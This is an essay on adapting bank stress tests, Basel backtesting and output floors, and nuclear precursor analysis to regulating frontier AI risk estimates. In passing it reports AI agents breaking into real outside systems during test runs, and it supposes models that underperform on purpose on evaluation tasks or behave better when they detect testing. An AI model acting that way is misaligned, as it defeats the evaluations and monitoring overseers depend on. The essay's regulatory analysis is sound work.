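Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the old test had little transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). In the staff memo, Fed staff add that disclosure could let outside academics and analysts improve the models, help banks plan, and let investors judge a bank's risks for themselves. They concede that it might also delay changes to the models while risks build up in areas where the test is lenient.

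Barr cast the only vote against, both in 2025 and in 2026. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, makes ten objections, several of which would apply to any regulator that publishes its calculations:

- Banks will object to the parts of a model that make their requirements too high and keep quiet about the parts that make them too low, so each round of comments will tend to weaken the test.
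- If every bank manages its risks with the Fed's model in mind, they will neglect their own, and an error in that one model will spread through the whole system. Barr calls this a "model monoculture".
- Banks will crowd into the assets that the model favors.
- The Fed can't take the details back once it has published them.

Barr also thinks the test has already become easier. He says the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have left banks with about $115 billion more projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test than the existing models. The Fed replied that a new model of banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the income model relies on the industry's own estimates, which banks will have a reason to make more optimistic. If they did, the American test would have the same weakness as the European one.

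Barr would rather stop using the test to set capital requirements, raise those requirements by ordinary regulation to make up the difference, and keep the models unpublished. Supervisors could then use harsher and stranger scenarios without defending each one as the basis of a legal requirement. The Fed has already tried some scenarios without using them to set capital requirements, including high inflation in a weak economy and the failure of large firms that trade with banks. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called Barr's plan poor policy and inconsistent with the law, according to Banking Dive.

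The mortgage case supports Barr's warning that a published model becomes hard to change. His warning about gaming also has some support, but the macro hedges appeared before the Fed disclosed its equations, so keeping the models secret doesn't prevent gaming. Supervisors noticed the hedges and objected, which seems to have worked. An AI regulator could publish its formulas and still keep its scenarios partly secret. The Fed gave up that secrecy when it agreed to take comments on its scenarios in advance.

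### Giving every firm the same portfolio

Supervisors who let banks use in-house models can compare the models by asking every bank to rate the same assets. The Basel Committee and the EBA have both run such exercises, which are called hypothetical-portfolio exercises because a bank need not own the loans it rates.

Suppose a supervisor sends five banks a file describing the same 100 companies. Four banks put the average chance of default at 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%, and the fifth puts it at 0.4%. Because all five assessed the same companies, the fifth bank can't say that it has safer customers, as it could if it were assessing its own loans. The supervisor can therefore ask which part of the bank's model produces the low figure. There may be a good reason, such as loan records from a region with few defaults.

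The comparison reveals outliers but not errors that all the banks share. If the true rate is 2%, all five estimates are too low, but the supervisor learns this only about the fifth. Banks may also move their estimates toward the middle to avoid attention, even when an unusual estimate was right. And a bank that knows it is being compared can rate the file more carefully than it rates its own loans.

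### A standard scenario set for AI

No AI regulator has a stress test like these. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. A regulator could go further and write some of the scenarios itself. It would have to do much of this from scratch because, according to the paper, published AI scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks, and seldom follow the whole path from the source of danger to the harm.

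For one attack from the running example, the regulator's instructions might look like this.

| Part of the calculation | Who supplies it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Regulator | A criminal group with two trained programmers |
| Attempts a year | Regulator | 200 |
| Baselines | Regulator | 2% success at the hard step without AI, and 4.5% with AI models on sale on a set date |
| Success at the hard step with the new AI model | Developer | From its tests |
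| Success at the remaining steps | Regulator | 10% |
| Cost of an attack | Regulator | $500 million |
| Share of the added harm that safeguards stop | Developer | From its tests |
| Reporting units | Regulator | Added harm in dollars a year, and the chance of at least a billion dollars of damage in a year |

The 200 attempts are an assumption, like 10% unemployment, so a developer can't lower its result by arguing that few criminals would try. For the same reason, the result is the harm to expect *if* criminals make 200 attempts, not a forecast.

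In the second section, the choice of baseline, safeguards and scenarios lowered an estimate by a factor of 60. If the regulator fixes the baseline and requires both scenarios, the developer can lower the estimate only by a factor of five, through what it claims about how well its safeguards work. With no AI as the baseline, it can report anything from 60 million to 300 million dollars.

#### What remains in the parameters

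European banks were given a common scenario but could still lower their projected losses through their own models. AI developers could likewise lower the harm they report through the two numbers they supply. Suppose two companies run the scenario in the table and measure added harm against the no-AI baseline. The first estimates a 5% chance of success at the hard step and assumes its safeguards stop half the added harm, so it reports 150 million dollars. The second estimates 3% and 90%, and reports 10 million. Everything else is the same, so the regulator knows that the fifteenfold gap comes from these two numbers. The difference in estimated success accounts for a factor of three, and the difference in safeguards for a factor of five.

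If both AI models solved 60 of the same 100 hacking tasks, the regulator would have reason to doubt the second company's 3%. It could follow the Fed and apply one formula to every developer's test scores. The formula in the previous section's invented plan converts 60 solved tasks to 5%, which raises the second company's result to 30 million dollars.

A common formula has Barr's monoculture problem, though. If a score of 60 actually corresponds to an 8% success rate, the regulator will understate the added harm of every AI model with that score by half. Developers could also train their AI models to do badly on those 100 tasks without making them any less useful to criminals, much as banks might buy assets for which the Fed's model projects small losses. The regulator can guard against both problems by replacing the tasks and by letting developers report their own estimate beside the official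 one. It shouldn't penalize a developer for reporting a higher figure, because that information is valuable.

The regulator could also adapt the idea of hypothetical portfolios by choosing an older AI model that anyone can download and asking every developer to estimate its risk under the same scenario. A company that gives the old model 3% when the others give 5% probably has a lenient method. If a company agrees with the others about the old model but is far more optimistic about its own, it should explain why.

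#### Scenarios held back until the test

A developer that knows every scenario can train its filters to recognize those scenarios and little else. The regulator could write 30 variations of the attack, publish 20 chosen at random, and keep the other 10 secret until the test. If the choice weren't random, the developer could blame a poor result on the secret variations being harder.

Suppose an AI model would add $300 million in harm a year without safeguards, and its filters stop 90% of that harm in the published versions of the scenario but 60% in the sealed ones. The remaining harm is then $30 million a year based on the published versions and $120 million based on the sealed ones. The regulator should use the $120 million estimate, since criminals won't keep to the published versions. With only ten sealed versions, a gap of a few percentage points between the two results could be due to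 chance.

After the test, the regulator can show the sealed scenarios to the developer, hear any objection that they were unrealistic, and write new ones for next time. This gives the developer the appeal that Bowman wanted without revealing the scenarios in advance. The public version may have to leave out technical details that would help an attacker. Sealed scenarios also don't help if an AI model can tell whenever it is being tested and behaves better during tests.

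An AI regulator's scenarios have to change faster than the Fed's. Under the 2025 proposal, the Fed would publish its scenarios in October, finalize them by mid-February and announce results in June. An AI developer may release several AI models in those eight months. A regulator could consult once a year on the structure of the scenarios and update the baseline every quarter without consultation. The Fed's proposal makes a similar allowance for small changes to the Fed's own models. A change would count as material only if it moved some bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1. Every parameter, like a registered plan, should also have an expiry date.

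#### Dangers that nobody listed

Passing every scenario on the regulator's list shows nothing about how a developer would do on other scenarios. The list may even do harm if the developer stops looking for dangers itself and moves its staff to the listed ones, as Barr expects banks to do. A single list would also give all developers the same gaps, whereas the gaps would differ if each developer had its own list.

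American law requires the largest banks to run their own stress tests in addition to the Fed's. An AI regulator could likewise require each developer to add scenarios that fit its own products. It could also ask for a reverse stress test, in which the developer starts from a disaster, such as its AI model causing a billion dollars of damage, and works backward to how it could have happened. A developer has little reason to volunteer a scenario that makes only its own model look dangerous, so the regulator should add the best submissions to the set used to test every developer. Some could begin as trial scenarios with no penalties, like the ones the Fed has tried.

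At least one scenario should cover the industry as a whole. The Fed's test leaves out how one failing bank can bring down others, and Barr gives this omission as a reason to make the test's other assumptions cautious. If AI developers are tested one at a time, each could pass even though together they add several times as much harm as any one of them, as with the five companies in the second section. To find the total, the regulator has to combine the companies' results itself, which it can do only if they all used the same attackers, baseline and units.

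## Checking estimates against events and allowing for error

A stress test shows what a risk model predicts for a given scenario, but not whether the prediction is right. A regulator can learn more by backtesting, or comparing past estimates with what later happened. Bank supervisors do this with trading losses, which is practical because a bank has a new result every trading day. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so a regulator has to test the parts of an estimate that it can compare with events and allow for error in the rest.

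### The traffic-light test for trading losses

A bank that uses its own risk model for trading calculates a value at risk each day, a loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count these breaches over 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate risk model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches on average. Because the count varies by chance, supervisors sort the results into three zones. The last three columns show how often a bank would land in each zone if its true breach rate were 1%, as it promised, or instead 2% or 5%.

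| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow (now officially "amber") | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% | 19% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 80.5% |

Going from green to red raises the multiplier by a third, and the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the risk model. The first step up, from 1.50 to 1.70, adds 13%, which is roughly the size of the error it corrects. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the bank's estimate on 2% of days instead of the intended 1%. If daily results follow a bell curve, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 13% larger than the loss exceeded on 2% of days.

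The yellow zone exists because no single cut-off makes it rare both to reject an accurate risk model and to accept an inaccurate one, according to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more breaches would reject 11% of accurate models and still accept 44% of those with breaches at twice the promised rate. In the yellow zone, the bank can therefore offer more information about its model before the supervisor acts.

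Two of the rules for counting breaches would suit AI safeguards. Supervisors treat a day with missing data as a breach, so a bank can't avoid a breach by losing the record of it. They also count breaches twice, once using the bank's actual results and once using the results it would have had if its positions had stayed unchanged, and take the higher count. Otherwise, fees and trades made during the day could hide a poor risk model. An AI regulator could likewise count the dangerous requests that a filter missed, even if a human reviewer caught them afterward.

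### Why the test fails for catastrophes

If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A record without catastrophes would be surprising if that chance were below 5%, so statisticians treat the value of *p* at which it equals 5% as a 95% upper limit. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

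The same formula works for flights. Before the Challenger accident, 24 Shuttle flights had ended safely, which gives an upper limit of about 3/24, or 1 in 8, on the failure rate. The record therefore could not be used to choose between the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. It was even consistent with the rate of about 1 in 10 that NASA calculated much later.

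A developer that claims a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would need some 30,000 years without a catastrophe to support the claim from its record alone. If ten developers pooled their records, each would still need 3,000 years. The years also wouldn't be comparable, since the AI models, the safeguards and the attackers all change.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than a year without one. Suppose the developer puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and a second team puts it at 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe favors the developer's estimate by a factor of only 1.01, while a catastrophe favors the second team's by a factor of 100. Backtesting therefore usually can't expose a bad estimate of a rare disaster until the disaster has happened.

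### Near misses and other frequent events

Nuclear regulators faced the same problem and began studying near misses. In 1979, after a recommendation by the Lewis panel, the NRC set up a program to look for accident precursors, events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how its analysts review operating experience at US plants and calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already happened. An event counts as a precursor if that probability, or the increase in it, is at least 1 in a million, according to Reyes in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

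In a hypothetical case, a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The other one works, so nobody is hurt. But if it had a 2% chance of failing, and operators then had a 5% chance of not restoring power in time, the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. The NRC calls an event with that probability or higher a "significant" precursor.

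In 2024, nuclear plants filed 165 event reports. Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24 as possible accident precursors (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). In an older summary, the NRC counted 138 precursors in a decade, with the last significant one found in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant. No U.S. reactor core melted during that decade, but counting precursors let the agency see whether things were getting worse.

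#### AI incidents as precursors

The AI incidents disclosed in 2026 could serve the same purpose. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs and broke into real outside systems in three incidents, or about once in 47,000 runs. If the company had forecast one incident per million runs, it would have expected 0.14 incidents, and the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 2,400. The runs were not independent, so the actual chance would have been higher, but a regulator would still have had good reason to question the forecast.

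An analyst could also estimate how close an incident came to catastrophe. For example, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the analyst could estimate the chance that agents in such a position would go on to cause a disaster. Suppose that chance were 1 in 10,000 and three similar incidents happened every year. This path alone would then carry a yearly risk of about 3 in 10,000, so a developer that put its total yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 would have to explain the difference. It could not blame bad luck, as it might if three incidents had happened in only one year.

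The 1 in 10,000 figure is the weak point. The NRC calculates such figures with its own risk models of each plant, built on decades of equipment records, but AI analysts would have to rely mostly on judgment. If their risk model omits the way a break-in could turn into a disaster, the incident will look harmless.

The count also depends on how thoroughly the developer searches for incidents. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to find one of its break-ins. A developer with poor monitoring will report few incidents, so a regulator should ask how many records the developer searched and test the search with planted examples.

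#### Scoring a developer's forecasts

Regulators can learn more from frequent events by asking developers to forecast them. For example, developers could forecast whether outside testers will get past a certain safeguard within a week, or how a model will score on a test it hasn't taken.

A common way to score such forecasts is to count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, square the gap between that number and the forecast probability, and average the results. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Suppose 20 safeguards are tested for a week. The developer gives each a 10% chance of failing, a second team gives each 30%, and six fail. The developer scores 0.25 and the second team 0.21. If each safeguard had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of six or more failures would have been about 1%.

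A good forecasting score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a developer may forecast filter failures well and still be far too optimistic about catastrophes. If it forecasts filter failures badly, the regulator has a reason to doubt every estimate that depends on those filters.

### Acting on a number that may be wrong

#### Deciding on a high estimate

The simplest precaution is to compare the limit with a high estimate instead of the average. In the first section, nine combinations of success rate and attack cost gave expected harms from 40 million to 1.44 billion dollars a year, with an average of 500 million. If the limit is 850 million, the average is well below it. But if the regulator uses the second-highest result, 900 million, the developer has to add safeguards.

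The developer could also look for better evidence. If insurers' records showed that an attack costs between 400 and 600 million dollars, instead of between 100 and 900 million, the average would stay at 500 million but the high estimate would fall to 800 million, below the limit. The rule therefore rewards research that reduces uncertainty, but it also rewards developers for pretending to be certain, so the regulator should check their ranges against events. If a developer's 90% ranges contain the right answer only 60% of the time, they are too narrow.

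Even a high estimate covers only the scenarios in the risk model. If scenarios missing from the model made the true risk ten times as large, the estimate would have to stay below 85 million dollars to keep the total under 850 million. Nobody knows the right factor for AI, but leaving it out means assuming that the model includes every scenario.

#### A floor under the firm's own figure

The Basel banking rules use an output floor to guard against unduly low estimates from banks' own risk models. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with standard weights set by regulators, and it can't use a total below 72.5% of the standard result. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CEPS, works through an example from the Basel Committee. The bank's own method gives risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard method gives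 140, so the floor is 101.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs 8.12 in capital instead of 6.08, which is still less than the 11.2 it would need under the standard method.

According to the Basel Committee (2025), the floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025, but some of these are still phasing it in. The EU's floor is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the floor for the bank in the example is 77, so the floor has almost no effect for now. Britain's rules start on January 1, 2027 (Eurofi, *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3*, 2026), and its floor is also due to reach 72.5% by 2030.

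In March 2026, US regulators instead proposed that the largest banks stop using approaches that rely on their internal models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Arnal and Lannoo point out that banks would then use internal models mainly for market risk, so a general floor would have little effect.

France's bank regulator wants permanent changes to the EU's output floor, but Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). A senior official at the French regulator argues that inspections and repairs of banks' risk models have already dealt with the variation between banks (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Arnal and Lannoo reply that material variation remained even after the ECB's large review, and suspect that much of the complaint is about losing an advantage.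 The European Commission expects to propose legislation early in 2027 (Roux, 2026, *EU Commission cautiously frames sensitive debate on banking reforms*).

AI developers have no capital requirement, but a regulator could make them carry insurance in proportion to estimated harm. Suppose the regulator's standard scenarios put the harm at 300 million dollars a year and the developer's own risk model puts it at 60 million. With a 72.5% floor, the developer would have to insure 217.5 million. An estimate below that would not reduce the required insurance, even if it reflected a real improvement, until the regulator updated the standard calculation. Basel applies the floor to a bank's total, so a very low figure for one kind of risk can be offset by a high figure for another. An AI regulator could avoid this by setting a separate floor for each kind of harm.

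#### Surcharges after missed warnings

Basel's multiplier raises capital requirements by at most a third for banks whose losses have exceeded their estimates too often. Evidence from banks suggests that such penalties are too weak to make honest reporting profitable. AI risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, so the penalty should grow with the error. If a developer forecasts that its filter will miss 2% of dangerous requests and outside testers find that it misses 8%, the regulator could quadruple the estimate of harm from missed requests until a new test shows an improvement.

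A surcharge for every incident would encourage developers to report fewer of them. The regulator could charge little or nothing for an incident that a developer finds and reports promptly, and much more for one that somebody else finds.

#### Margins that don't depend on probability

The NRC uses numerical limits to help judge changes that plant owners propose. It treats an increase of less than 1 in a million in the yearly chance of core damage as very small. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000, and normally won't consider a larger one. Even if the increase is within these limits, the owner must also preserve the plant's safety margins and its "defense in depth", which means having several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them.

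A safety margin is the gap between the conditions a part is expected to face and the conditions that would break it. Suppose a pipe would burst at 200 units of pressure and the rules limit it to 100. The pipe will still hold at 120, even if analysts badly underestimated the probability of the pressure getting that high.

AI regulators could similarly require that no single setting can turn off both a filter and its logging, as one did on Anthropic's contractor platforms. They could also require safeguards before an AI model reaches the level experts consider dangerous, for instance at 40 solved tasks out of 100 if that level is 60. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends such margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. The drawback is that some harmless AI models will have safeguards they don't need.

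### Should regulators ask for probabilities at all?

Regulators may still want estimates this prone to error, because a number gives critics something definite to challenge. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine the safety policies of five AI companies as they stood in early 2025 or before. None of the policies provided for estimating probabilities. Anthropic's left out highly persuasive AI because the company didn't yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that Anthropic could have justified the omission with a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage, but not with a lack of understanding.

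They want developers to include a figure for dangers nobody has thought of, even if it is a guess, and to revise it as they learn more. They think companies avoid publishing risk estimates because an honest total would look unacceptable.

When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers' policies, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A company that states no limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine that limit. The researchers work at SaferAI, which builds quantitative risk models, so they have some interest in companies adopting measurable limits. Still, anyone can check whether the policies state a limit.

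Critics mainly object that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and how to count cases of it. Advanced AI may cause some harms that nobody has imagined, and a probability means little if it refers to an unknown set of events. People also tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen.

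The problem is worse when data are scarce, because a precise figure can circulate for years before anyone disowns it, as happened with the NRC's one-in-five-billion figure for deaths near reactors.

Carpenter and colleagues still see a role for numerical estimates. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process to find dangers they had missed. The US government has set a similar task in terrorism insurance, asking insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta. Separating the groups helps because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story may overestimate its probability. But the underwriters can assess only the stories they receive, so the total still leaves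 out any danger the writers didn't imagine.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, take a middle position, based on a meeting of experts in Oxford. They would use numbers where the evidence allows, as in cybersecurity, where minor attacks will probably come before major ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them. Where the error bars are too wide, they would sort AI models into tiers by comparing them with written scenarios. They consider the severity of losing control of an AI system hard to estimate.

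This is sensible, but it excuses developers from giving numbers for some of the worst dangers, and a developer could exaggerate its uncertainty to qualify for the exemption. A regulator could prevent that by asking for estimates of the individual steps that lead to a harm, even where it doesn't trust an estimate of the overall risk. For example, outside testers can check a forecast that monitors will catch 95% of planted misbehavior, even though nobody can verify a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing control of an AI model.

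#### Combining prohibitions with probabilities

Another proposal is to prohibit a few things outright and use probabilities for everything else. A regulator might forbid developers to run an AI model without a tested way to shut it down, or to release one that has given substantial help with a biological weapon in outside tests. These bans would apply however low the developer estimated the risk to be. For other risks, such as ordinary cybercrime, the regulator would still compare expected harm with a limit.

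The prohibitions are for cases where an enormous harm has a tiny estimated probability, because they don't depend on that estimate being right. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster means an expected harm of $100 million a year, which a regulator might accept. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, and decades without a disaster wouldn't reveal the mistake.

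This approach depends on a clear trigger. Inspectors can check whether a shutdown test succeeded, but a rule that "no AI model may pose a serious risk of catastrophe" brings back the argument over the estimate. Choosing the triggers still takes some judgment of probability, because a regulator that banned everything with a conceivable path to disaster would ban most useful AI. The list of prohibitions can also have gaps, like any list of scenarios, so an AI model that violates none of them still needs a risk assessment.

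Developers will ask for exceptions, especially when a competitor in another country faces no such rule. So the regulator should state in advance what evidence would justify lifting each prohibition, such as results from repeated shutdown tests by an outside team. A lower risk estimate from the developer's own risk model shouldn't be enough.
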